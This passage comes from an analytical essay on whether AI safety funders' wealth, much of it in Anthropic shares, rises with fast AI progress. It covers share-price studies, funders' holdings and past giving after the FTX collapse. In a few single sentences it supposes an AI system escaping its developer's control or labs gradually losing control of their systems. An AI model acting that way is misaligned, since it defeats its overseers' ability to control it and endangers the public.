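Moskovitz used to sit in on Anthropic's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. In early 2025, he and his wife moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article, published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that put the stake at billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

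The only precise figures come from Bass (2026), a commentator who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic. Bass claimed that the stake belongs to Good Ventures Foundation, which Tuna and Moskovitz set up, and that it grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. The second figure may be the first scaled up by the growth in Anthropic's valuation. A funding round valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* put it at $965 billion in June 2026, nearly sixteen times as much. Sixteen times $500 million is $8 billion, and a little dilution from new shares would explain the difference.

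If Bass's figure is right and the nonprofit has sold nothing, the stake was worth about $11 billion at the listing price, around eleven times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. This estimate depends on unconfirmed assumptions, but it fits the *Times*'s description.

It would help to know which nonprofit holds the shares, because payout rules differ. A US private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, or roughly $550 million on $11 billion, while a donor-advised fund has no minimum. Even a private foundation could meet the requirement with grants for malaria or farm animals, which the couple also support, so the rule doesn't guarantee any money for AI safety. The transfer does commit the money to charity more firmly than the pledges of Anthropic's founders do, since donors can't normally take back a gift to a nonprofit.

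Their best-known other assets are shares in Meta and in Asana, which makes software for managing work. Both companies are publicly traded, so these shares are easier to sell than the Anthropic stake. The shares also affect how the couple's wealth responds to AI, because Meta builds AI models and Asana could gain from AI or lose customers to it. Counting only the Anthropic shares would probably overstate how much the couple's fortune depends on one company.

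Moskovitz told the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and he wants Anthropic and its competitors to slow down. He doesn't describe the investment as a hedge, but it now has much the same financial effect as one, because the stake rises in value when investors expect Anthropic to profit from AI.

### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, comes closer to deliberate mission hedging. His stated policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and was still among the early investors who stood to gain when the company filed to go public five years later.

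He hasn't published the size of his stake. The amount he invested wouldn't be enough to work out what he owns now, because later funding rounds diluted the first investors and an investor may sell privately before a listing. If he has kept his shares, the 180-day lock-up probably applies to him, as it does to most holders.

Tallinn also owns cryptocurrency. He publicly pledged that each year from 2020 to 2024 he would fund grants worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, so that year's minimum was $42 million.

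Cryptocurrency trades all day, every day, so Tallinn could use it to pay for grants while his Anthropic shares are locked up. It might also limit his losses if Anthropic did badly, but only if the two don't fall together. They did in one week of November 2026, when Bitcoin dropped below $60,000, its lowest price in two years, and a broader sell-off in AI shares pulled Anthropic down.

None of this wealth is legally committed to safety, but Tallinn's stated policy is to spend it on safety, and he has a long record of doing so. That may well be more reliable evidence than a formal pledge from someone who has never given much.

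### Other funders, with and without AI shares

At least two more organizations that fund safety work have links to Anthropic's first funding round. The investors named in the company's announcement included the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaker that has since changed its name, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt's philanthropic organization, Schmidt Sciences, funds AI safety research. Much of his fortune came from shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which builds AI models and is a large shareholder in Anthropic. Neither investor's current stake in Anthropic is public.

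Money in hedge funds is even harder to trace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs a fund called Situational Awareness that bets on the growth of AI. Large investment managers in the United States must report their holdings of listed shares every quarter but don't have to report whose money they manage. A safety donor could have most of their wealth in such a fund without any public record of it.

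Some large funders have little or no direct exposure to AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and makes grants, got most of its money from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Governments fund safety research from taxes, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Tax revenue may grow if AI speeds up the economy, but it doesn't move with Anthropic's share price from week to week.

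Organizations that pass on other people's money are easy to misclassify if one looks only at their own reserves. EA Funds and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, may keep most of their reserves in cash and still have much less to grant when AI shares fall, because their donors own those shares. The field portfolio should therefore include the donors' wealth but not the grants that regranters expect to make from it, since including both would count the same money twice.

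### The main holdings compared

| Owner | Assets | Size | Can the owner change the plan? | When the assets can be sold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Pledged Anthropic shares | $112 billion at $83 | Yes | Part from mid-May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Company filing, reported by Canelakes and Sataua |
| Anthropic's employees | Pledged Anthropic shares | About $20 billion at $83 | Unclear until they deliver the shares | Mostly by mid-May 2027 | Press estimate from the filing |
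| Anthropic | Matching shares | $46 billion at $83 | Depends on employees' gifts | After the gifts | Company filing, reported by Faisal |
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic shares | $70 billion at $83 | Largely, since Anthropic owns the fund | No timetable | Company filing and announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI equity and rights to shares | $167 billion at end of 2025 | Only within its nonprofit purposes | No public market at that date | Foundation's valuation |
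| Unnamed nonprofit | Moskovitz and Tuna's former Anthropic stake | Billions, perhaps $11 billion at $83 | Donors can't normally take it back | Probably by mid-May 2027 | Spokesman; Bass for the unconfirmed figure |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Meta and Asana shares, among others | No reliable current total | Yes, for what they own personally | Listed shares | Public record |
| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic shares and cryptocurrency | Not public | Yes | Cryptocurrency now, Anthropic shares probably by mid-May 2027 | Own statements and company announcements |

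The largest sums in the table belong to owners who have broad purposes or can change their plans. The data are poorest for the holdings most likely to fund safety research, those of Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn. An estimate of the funding ratio that starts with the largest published figures will therefore give most weight to money that may never go to safety research.

Even an owner committed to donating can lose the assets. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, while its founder was still a major donor. After the exchange collapsed, its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to repay customers and other creditors. Counting the stake as future safety funding in early 2022 would have been a mistake, even though it more than doubled in value.

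### Whether most of the wealth is in Anthropic

In March 2026, a writer on the discussion site LessWrong guessed, with caveats, that a supermajority of longtermist wealth was Anthropic equity. Longtermists think that improving the far future should be a major priority, and many of them support AI safety for that reason.

The result depends mostly on whose money counts as longtermist. Suppose a supermajority means two thirds. If Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake is worth $11 billion and no other Anthropic shares count, the guess is right only if longtermists have less than $5.5 billion outside Anthropic. That seems unlikely, given the couple's other assets and Tallinn's cryptocurrency. If a tenth of the founders' pledge, the employees' pledges and the match will also go to longtermist causes, that adds nearly $18 billion of Anthropic stock, and the guess is right if other longtermist assets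 total less than about $14 billion. If a third of those commitments will, the limit is about $35 billion.

So the guess is plausible if a meaningful fraction of Anthropic's founders and staff are longtermists who will follow through, but doubtful if one counts only established funders. Longtermist wealth also differs from AI safety wealth, because longtermists give to other causes, such as preventing pandemics, and some people who fund AI safety aren't longtermists. Counting the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion as longtermist would probably make the guess false.

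If the claim was true in March, it is more likely to be true now. The rise from the last private price to the listing price would by itself lift Anthropic from two thirds of a portfolio to about 74%, if nobody sold and the other assets kept the same value. A fall to $55 a share would bring Anthropic below two thirds.

Donors may have protected themselves against a fall in AI shares by buying options that pay if the shares fall, borrowing against stock or agreeing to a private sale, none of which would appear in a list of their shares or necessarily become public. Such protection is probably rare for Anthropic shares at the moment, because lock-up agreements usually forbid holders to hedge as well as to sell. Many of the people whose giving depends most on Anthropic therefore can't do much to reduce that dependence until spring 2027. A donor with cash or other listed shares can already buy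 assets that would do better if Anthropic did badly.

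## Whether AI shares gain value when AI advances quickly

Fast AI progress will make safety funders who own AI shares richer only if it raises the profits that investors expect from AI companies as a group, and if the companies those funders have invested in earn a good part of those profits. AI could improve quickly while competition keeps every company's profits low, or while most of the profit goes to a company in which no safety funder has a stake.

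### Chip shares and AI progress before 2022

In 2022, Michael Dickens tried to find the correlation between AI progress and the returns on shares that a donor could buy. A correlation is 1 if two things always rise and fall in step, 0 if they show no tendency to move together, and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. Dickens had few AI companies to choose from. Giant firms such as Google did much of the best research, but AI was a small part of their business, and all but one of the dozen or so funds specializing in AI shares were less than four years old. Dickens therefore used an index of semiconductor companies, which had data back to 2008, and compared its yearly returns with three measures of progress in machine learning.

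| Measure of progress | Years | Correlation with semiconductor shares | Correlation with the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement on benchmark tests | 2008–2021 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Growth in computing power used by models | 2012–2021 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Growth in models' number of parameters | 2012–2021 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The benchmark scores came from a collection of dozens of tests, including chess ratings and image recognition, kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The other two measures track the size of models (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). Dickens scaled them down because performance improves much more slowly than size. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, did almost as well as chip shares on two of the three measures. Chip shares did better on computing power, as one would expect, because using more computing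 power to train a model means buying or renting more chips.

Dickens also checked how well shares track success in other industries. Across 66 industries between 1973 and 2013, the average correlation between an industry's revenue growth and its share returns, weighted by industry size, was 0.21. It fell to 0.04 after he subtracted the overall market's performance. His best guess was that a simple AI hedge would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress, and that even a carefully designed one would be unlikely to exceed 0.5. At 0.3, AI progress would account for only 9% of the variation in the hedge's returns.

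These are weak measurements. With ten yearly observations, a measured correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. Share prices also respond to expectations, so if investors foresee a breakthrough a year before it shows up in test scores, a same-year comparison will miss the connection. A donor mainly needs to know whether AI shares would be worth more after several years of fast progress than after several years of slow progress. The correlation over several years could be much higher than the yearly one, because much of the noise in share prices cancels out.

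### Anthropic's value and forecasts of AI progress

Anthropic's shares should track AI progress more closely than chip shares did, because AI is the company's whole business. Its value rose during 2026, while some well-known forecasts shifted toward much faster AI progress.

| 2026 | Anthropic's value | Forecast from the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | AI replaces human programmers in late 2029 |
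| April–May | $965 billion | AI replaces human programmers in mid-2028 |
| November | $1.5 trillion | AI replaces even the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 |

The programmer dates are median forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its "AI 2027" scenario. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the change between them. The November forecast comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. It concerns a harder task than programming, so the forecasts moved even further than the dates suggest.

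Three pairs of numbers can't establish a correlation, since anything that grew during 2026 would fit them equally well. The forecasts and valuations also aren't independent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added AI company revenue to the evidence for its forecast of when AI will replace programmers. When Anthropic's sales grow quickly, investors pay more for the company and these forecasters may expect faster progress, even if the technology hasn't improved more than people expected.

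Sales growth could explain much of the rise in Anthropic's value. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, though it lost $42 billion that year. Between the funding rounds of March 2025 and February 2026, its value rose about sixfold, from $61.5 billion to $380 billion. The periods don't match exactly, but investors seem to have paid less per dollar of revenue in the later round. If they had mainly become more confident that AI was about to transform the economy, one would expect them to have paid more.

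The rise in the company's total value also overstates what its shareholders gained. Total value rose 55% between May and November, while the share price rose 41%. Part of the difference is that the November total includes newly issued shares and shares that employees have yet to receive.

November 2026 offers a rough test of whether shares respond when experts raise their estimates of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of such a large acceleration by that month below 4% even in their most aggressive earlier model. They published their new forecast on November 10, and by November 18 many other people were revising theirs (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*).

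Anthropic priced its shares above the advertised range that same day, which fits the idea that its value rises with expected progress. But AI shares in general were struggling, and Anthropic was soon trading below its listing price. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on November 12 amid a scandal, and Tangermann adds that investors worried about the debt behind new data centers and about an incoming Congress hostile to them. Any effect the forecasts had on prices is impossible to separate from the effects of these other events. It's also possible that most investors had not heard of the METR report or didn't believe it. If those investors are wrong, AI shares should rise once faster progress shows up in profits, but that would be later than safety funders need the money.

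### How prices react when a company releases a model

Economists have looked for clearer evidence in the days and weeks around new AI model releases, when investors learn something about AI in particular.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that some shares gain when a leading lab releases a new model. The paper measured weekly growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026, using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. It then ranked companies by exposure, meaning how strongly their share prices moved with that growth. In the five days around a leading lab's release, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7%. The gap was 0.9% after adjusting for other known patterns in share returns, though the evidence for this smaller figure is fairly weak. Releases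 of less advanced models had less effect.

This is better evidence for a hedge than Dickens could find, but the shares that did well weren't simply those of AI companies. Retailers had the most positive exposure of any industry, and the gap between more and less exposed companies remained after controlling for semiconductor share returns. A donor who buys a basket of famous AI companies is therefore not buying the portfolio that did well in this study. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, much of it by software developers, and AI use is a better measure of the industry's sales than of its models' capabilities.

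Government bonds have also moved with AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It uses bonds because a safe bond's price mostly reflects how much investors value future money, while a share price also reflects expected profits. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points on average and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier.

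A bond's price rises when its yield falls. If the yield drops by 0.1 percentage points, a bond that makes its only payment after twenty years gains about 2% in value. If the pattern is real and continues, long-term bonds are a weak bet on fast AI progress. A funder who wants an asset that doesn't depend on AI would do better with cash or very short-term bonds, for which the study found no clear effect.

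But the pattern may not be general. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended an earlier version of the study to include open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by a similar amount around open ones, so the average effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AI forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, whereas Andrews and Farboodi found one in a later and somewhat different sample.

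It is also unclear what falling yields mean. In a standard model, people who expect to be much richer save less, which pushes yields up. A fall therefore suggests that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely. But Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI raises economic growth from 2% to 11% a year while safe interest rates fall almost to zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Andrews and Farboodi mention other possibilities, including that AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances. Investors apparently care about new AI models, but bond yields don't show whether they expect AI companies to make large profits.

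### When better AI lowers AI share prices

Two Chinese models show how AI progress can hurt AI shares. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model on mathematical and scientific tests at less than a tenth of the price. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which also performed close to the best models but was priced more like them. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared how share prices moved in the few days when investors reacted.

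| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Anthropic (futures traded before its listing) | not available | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures traded before any listing) | not available | −5.0% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |

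R1 was clearly an advance in AI, but investors sold Nvidia because they concluded that AI companies might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 hurt other Chinese labs most, probably because it was a credible substitute for their models. Taboga doesn't claim that the models caused all of these losses. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to the US–Iran war and selling semiconductor shares generally.

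A donor might think both releases made safety work more urgent, because they increased the number of companies near the frontier and because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If so, the need for safety work rose on days when many AI shares fell. But the losses may not last. Taboga reports that demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1, and argues that cheap open models mostly shift profits from one part of the industry to another.

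Taboga's explanation of which companies lose matters for the AI safety field because it owns so much Anthropic stock. Zhipu AI and MiniMax mostly sell access to their models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also build models, but they have other businesses and many existing customers, and their shares hardly fell. Anthropic's business is more like Zhipu's than Alibaba's, so cheap competitors could hurt it more than they would hurt Alphabet. The small drop in Anthropic's futures is mild evidence against this, but few people traded them.

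### Anthropic's first four days of trading

Anthropic's shares are widely seen as a stand-in for AI shares in general, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026), but they were a poor one in their first week. On November 19, they closed 17% above the listing price, although the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They fell 8.5% the next day.

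On Monday, November 23, Nvidia brought Huang back and its shares jumped more than 30%, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia restores Jensen Huang as president and CEO, shares jump 32.7%* (2026). The Nasdaq rose about 6%, and Anthropic fell 1.4%. Investors had learned who would run the most important chip company, but nothing new about how fast AI was improving. They took the news as good for much of the industry, though not for Anthropic.

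A plausible reason for the difference is that Huang's return would strengthen Anthropic's opponents, as Olson (2026) argued in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of the argument, *Why Jensen Huang's return at Nvidia spells trouble for Anthropic* (2026), Huang supports open-weight models and opposes bans on chip exports to China, while Dario Amodei takes the opposite side on both. Huang also gets on much better with the White House than Amodei does. If Olson is right, more competition from open models could increase chip sales while hurting Anthropic.

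Nvidia and Anthropic shares both fell sharply on Tuesday. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reported that Anthropic dropped to $75.61 before closing at $81.91. That close was 6.5% below Monday's and is a more recent firm price than the $87.64 used above to value the charitable pledges. At that price, the founders' pledge would be worth about $111 billion. *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) said the cause of the fall was not immediately clear.

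Four days are far too few to estimate a correlation. These days were also unusual, because Anthropic had sold only about 5% of its shares in the listing and lock-ups kept most of the rest off the market.

Still, each loose connection between AI progress and Anthropic's shares weakens the hedge. Suppose AI progress has a correlation of 0.5 with the returns of AI companies as a group, and those returns have a correlation of 0.6 with Anthropic's. If progress affects Anthropic's returns only through the group's, the correlation between progress and Anthropic's returns is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The true figure could be higher because Anthropic is one of the companies making the progress, and its shares may do very well if its own research makes AI advance quickly.

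### Fast worlds in which the field is short of money

The simplest way for the hedge to fail is for a rival to pull ahead of Anthropic. If OpenAI wins, the OpenAI Foundation becomes richer, though it also funds causes other than AI safety. If Google or Meta wins, the Alphabet and Meta shares that some funders own would offset part of the loss. If the winner is a Chinese lab or SpaceX, which has also invested heavily in AI, the large funders have no known holdings that would offset a fall in Anthropic's value.

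Cheap competition could instead hold down profits at all AI companies. Customers would get most of the benefit of better AI, and shareholders in the companies that build it would earn little, even though people might use AI more than ever. Owning shares in several AI companies would not help much. Funders would need shares in the businesses that gain from using AI, such as the retailers in Borri and colleagues' study, or in the makers of whatever remained scarce.

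Governments could also keep owners from profiting. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Anthropic wasn't publicly traded at the time, so we can't use its share price to measure how much investors thought the order had cost the company. Its value was higher in November than in May, so any damage was either temporary or smaller than the gains from other news. A longer ban could do much more harm. A government that seized the company might at least compensate shareholders, though perhaps at a price that didn't reflect what its models were about to be worth.

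If governments slow the whole industry, AI shares fall because AI is advancing more slowly, which is how the hedge is supposed to work. The hedge fails if a government holds back Anthropic while its competitors carry on. This risk may grow as AI advances, because frightening progress gives governments more reason to intervene. Lifland and colleagues followed their November forecast with a call to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI.

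An AI disaster might be the worst case for a funder who holds AI shares. Anthropic warned investors before its listing that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. If an AI system caused mass deaths or escaped its developer's control for a time, investors might expect lawsuits and strict regulation, and AI shares could crash just as governments became willing to listen to safety researchers. But governments might then spend far more on safety, making private donations less necessary. The disasters relevant to investment are those serious enough to sink share prices but early enough for safety work to help. A disaster that killed everyone is irrelevant because money would be useless afterward.

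Even a modest chance that the hedge fails can change what a small donor should buy. In the worked example with a need ratio of 2, a funding ratio of 3 and γ at 1, the AI share and the neutral asset did equal good. If the hedge instead fails in one fast world out of five, AI advances just as quickly in that world, but the AI share pays $0.50 instead of $2.00 and other funders spend only as much as in the slow world. An extra dollar then does three times as much good as in a fast world where the hedge works. Averaged over all worlds, the neutral asset does 20% more good than the AI share. About two thirds of that gap arises because the AI share pays less on average, and the rest because it fails when a dollar does the most good.

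### Whether falling AI shares mean disappointing AI

A 2026 post on the EA Forum, *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, makes the stronger claim that donations are probably most needed if advanced AI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably collapse in that case. Effective altruist donors who own shares in chip makers, AI labs and companies that profit from using AI would then have the least money when it is most needed.

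The post also raises an obvious objection. If AI shares fall, the most likely reason is that AI has turned out less powerful than people expected, so the danger would be less urgent when donors had less money. In response, the post only cites the technical evidence, presumably meaning that AI is so capable that it is unlikely to fall short of expectations.

That answer is somewhat persuasive. Suppose AI shares crash in 80% of worlds where AI advances slowly and 20% of worlds where it advances quickly. If a donor thought slow and fast progress were equally likely, a crash should raise their probability of slow progress to 80%. If they thought fast progress was 80% likely, a crash should raise their probability of slow progress to only 50%. The more confident a donor is that AI will advance quickly, the less a crash should reassure them. November 2026 is a small example, since shares fell while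 forecasters became more confident of fast progress.

The post's link between AI going badly and falling share prices is less convincing. AI companies might earn record profits while gradually losing control of their systems, or while a small group uses AI to seize power. Safety funders would then be rich until very late, but would have trouble spending the money in time, as Hillebrandt feared.

A donor who accepts the reply could still prefer assets that hold their value in a crash, if disappointing AI progress would cut other funders' spending by more than it cuts the need for safety work.

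## How far safety giving has followed funders' gains and losses

Pass-through is the change in a funder's annual safety grants divided by the change in its wealth. A foundation that gains $1 billion and then gives $50 million a year more to safety has a pass-through of 5% a year. Whether that is a lot depends on how much it gave before. If it used to grant 5% of its assets to safety each year, its safety grants have grown in proportion to its wealth, but if it used to grant 10%, they have grown only half as fast.

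The historical evidence is limited because few large donors have funded AI safety for long, and most of the big changes in their wealth came in 2022 or since the start of 2025.

### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to give away money from FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried and some of his colleagues. It hoped to spend at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, on AI safety, biosecurity and other work meant to improve the long-term future. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September it had committed about $160 million. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an EA Forum post, estimates that the fund awarded $150–200 million in all. Several of the bigger recipients were bioscience firms with no clear link to effective altruism, so AI safety got much less than that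 total.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not honor many of its commitments. Grantees who had been promised money but had not yet received it had little prospect of getting any.

Grantees who already had the money could lose it too. A US bankruptcy estate can try to recover gifts that an insolvent donor made in the two years before it filed, and the Future Fund was only nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, said it would return its $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several effective altruist organizations, settled with the estate for about $27 million, as much as it had received from FTX that year.

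Another commenter on the same post suggests that things could have gone quite differently if the movement had saved much of FTX's money. The reply is that unspent money was especially exposed to recovery by the bankruptcy estate. Saving can protect a field against a fall in its donors' wealth, but only if the donors have already given the money away and no court can take it back.

FTX's stake in Anthropic outlasted the fund. The estate sold about two thirds of it in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest that June for $452 million, at prices that valued the company at about $18 billion. If the estate had kept the stake and later share issues had diluted it by a third to a half, it would have been worth roughly $55–75 billion at Anthropic's listing price. The stake rose greatly in value as AI advanced quickly, but safety work received nothing from it.

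FTX filed for bankruptcy 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI safety lost one of its largest donors just as AI was about to attract far more money and attention.

### Coefficient Giving after technology shares fell

Coefficient Giving lost much of its expected funding in 2022 without any fraud. The effect on its giving is easiest to see in global health, because it announced in advance its planned giving to programs that GiveWell recommends. In late 2021 it tentatively planned to give them $500 million in 2022. By July, Meta's shares had lost about half their value since the start of the year, and Coefficient Giving cut the figure to $350 million.

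| Year | Change in Meta's share price | Grants to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +23% | $300 million |
| 2022 | −64% | $350 million |
| 2023 | +194% | About $100 million |

Coefficient Giving's grants seem to respond late to changes in its main donors' wealth. Read year by year, these numbers would mean that it gives more when those donors get poorer, which is surely wrong. The 2022 figure was 17% above the year before but 30% below the plan. The plan is the better comparison for pass-through, since it shows what the funder would have given had shares held up. The deeper cut came in 2023, while Meta's shares were recovering. The fall in shares doesn't explain the whole cut, because by then Coefficient Giving also saw good uses for the money in other areas.

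Coefficient Giving also became choosier. In July 2022 it raised the return it required of global health grants by 10% to 20%, and later by more. The change was more abrupt for AI safety and other longtermist work. In November 2022, days after FTX failed, Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments while staff worked out a higher bar for grants. During the pause, which lasted until late January 2023, Coefficient Giving invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants.

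The bar for longtermist grants rose because Coefficient Giving's own donors had less money and because FTX was no longer paying for projects that Coefficient Giving might otherwise have left to it. The second reason is a real example of the effect Christiano and Trammell described, where one funder's loss raises the value of everyone else's next dollar. A small donor with cash in December 2022 could have funded projects that a large funder would have paid for a year earlier.

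### Jaan Tallinn and cryptocurrency

Tallinn publishes what he gives each year, so readers can compare his grants with the price of ether and with the minimum he had pledged. That minimum depended on ether's lowest price that year.

| Year | Lowest ether price | Pledged minimum | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718 | $14 million | About $22 million |
| 2022 | $994 | $20 million | About $23 million |
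| 2023 | $1,190 | $24 million | About $44 million |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42 million | About $51 million |

Tallinn's grants rose slightly in 2022, even though ether lost about two thirds of its value that year. This is partly because his pledge was based on ether's lowest price each year, so he never had to give away the gains of 2021 at their peak and had less reason to cut back when they disappeared. From 2022 to 2024, both the lowest price and his grants slightly more than doubled. This suggests that his giving follows his wealth fairly closely over a few years but only loosely from one year to the next.

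The jump in 2023 is hard to interpret. Ether rose by about 90% that year, but the year before, FTX's collapse had left many safety groups short of money and ChatGPT had made their work seem more urgent. Tallinn may have given more because he was richer, because he thought the money would do more good, or both. He has said that his giving is correlated with his net worth and that it is needed more if AI progresses faster.

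Grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, but its evaluators sometimes wanted to make grants they couldn't. When someone on LessWrong asked whether Tallinn was short of liquid assets, he agreed and also mentioned cryptocurrency prices. So Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, could be getting much richer on paper while the price of ether still limited his grants.

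### Safety grants in 2025 and 2026

One estimate on LessWrong puts donations to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion in 2026, including $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving, with the total recently growing about 1.6-fold a year. Manifund's total is higher, at $1.85 billion, but includes only about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, so these figures could easily be off by a few hundred million dollars. If the growth rate was steady, the field received about $1 billion in 2025 and a little over $600 million in 2024.

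Anthropic's valuation grew nearly sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026. Safety grants evidently grew much less. The comparison is a bit unfair because most of Anthropic's owners had no easy way to sell, many of them had never funded safety work, and Coefficient Giving's main donors have a lot of wealth outside Anthropic.

A fairer test compares grants with the growth of safety donors' own investments. The LessWrong estimate assumes, for a separate calculation, that these investments could double each year while grants keep growing 1.6-fold. Grants as a share of donors' wealth would then fall by a fifth each year, and by about half over three years. According to the estimate, the field is already spending too little. That could be right even though safety grants have grown faster than most charities could manage, because donors' wealth would be growing faster still.

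Rising wealth may not have caused the growth in grants. Over the same period, forecasters began to expect powerful AI sooner, new safety organizations started up, and older ones became able to spend more. Any of these changes could have led a funder to give more in 2026, even if its assets had not grown.

### How much the OpenAI Foundation has given to AI safety

The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By the end of the year it held $167 billion, about $140 billion of it in equity. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of its year-end assets.

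Almost none of the $41 million could have gone to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports that $40.5 million went to 208 US community organizations, which leaves about half a million dollars for everything else. The foundation got most of its wealth in late October, so it had only two months to respond. Still, its 2025 grants would have been nearly the same if it had expected AI progress to stall.

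Giving picked up sharply in 2026. The foundation approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and has paid out several hundred million of it, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. At that pace it would commit $1.5 billion in a year, or about 0.9% of its assets at the end of 2025. It isn't subject to the 5% payout rule for private foundations, which would require it to pay out about $7 billion a year on its equity alone.

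The foundation's announcements account for roughly two thirds of the $1 billion.

| Purpose | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jobs and the economic effects of AI | $250 million |
| AI Resilience | More than $130 million |
| Public datasets for health research | More than $125 million |
| Life sciences, especially Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| Community nonprofits | $59.5 million |

The figures for jobs, resilience and life sciences are from Inside Philanthropy (2026). They were plans when the OpenAI Foundation announced them, so it may not have approved all of that money. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced the datasets in *Public Data for Health*. Most of the community money is the $50 million for 163 nonprofits described in the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The foundation also has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services,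 but the two have not announced how they will split the cost.

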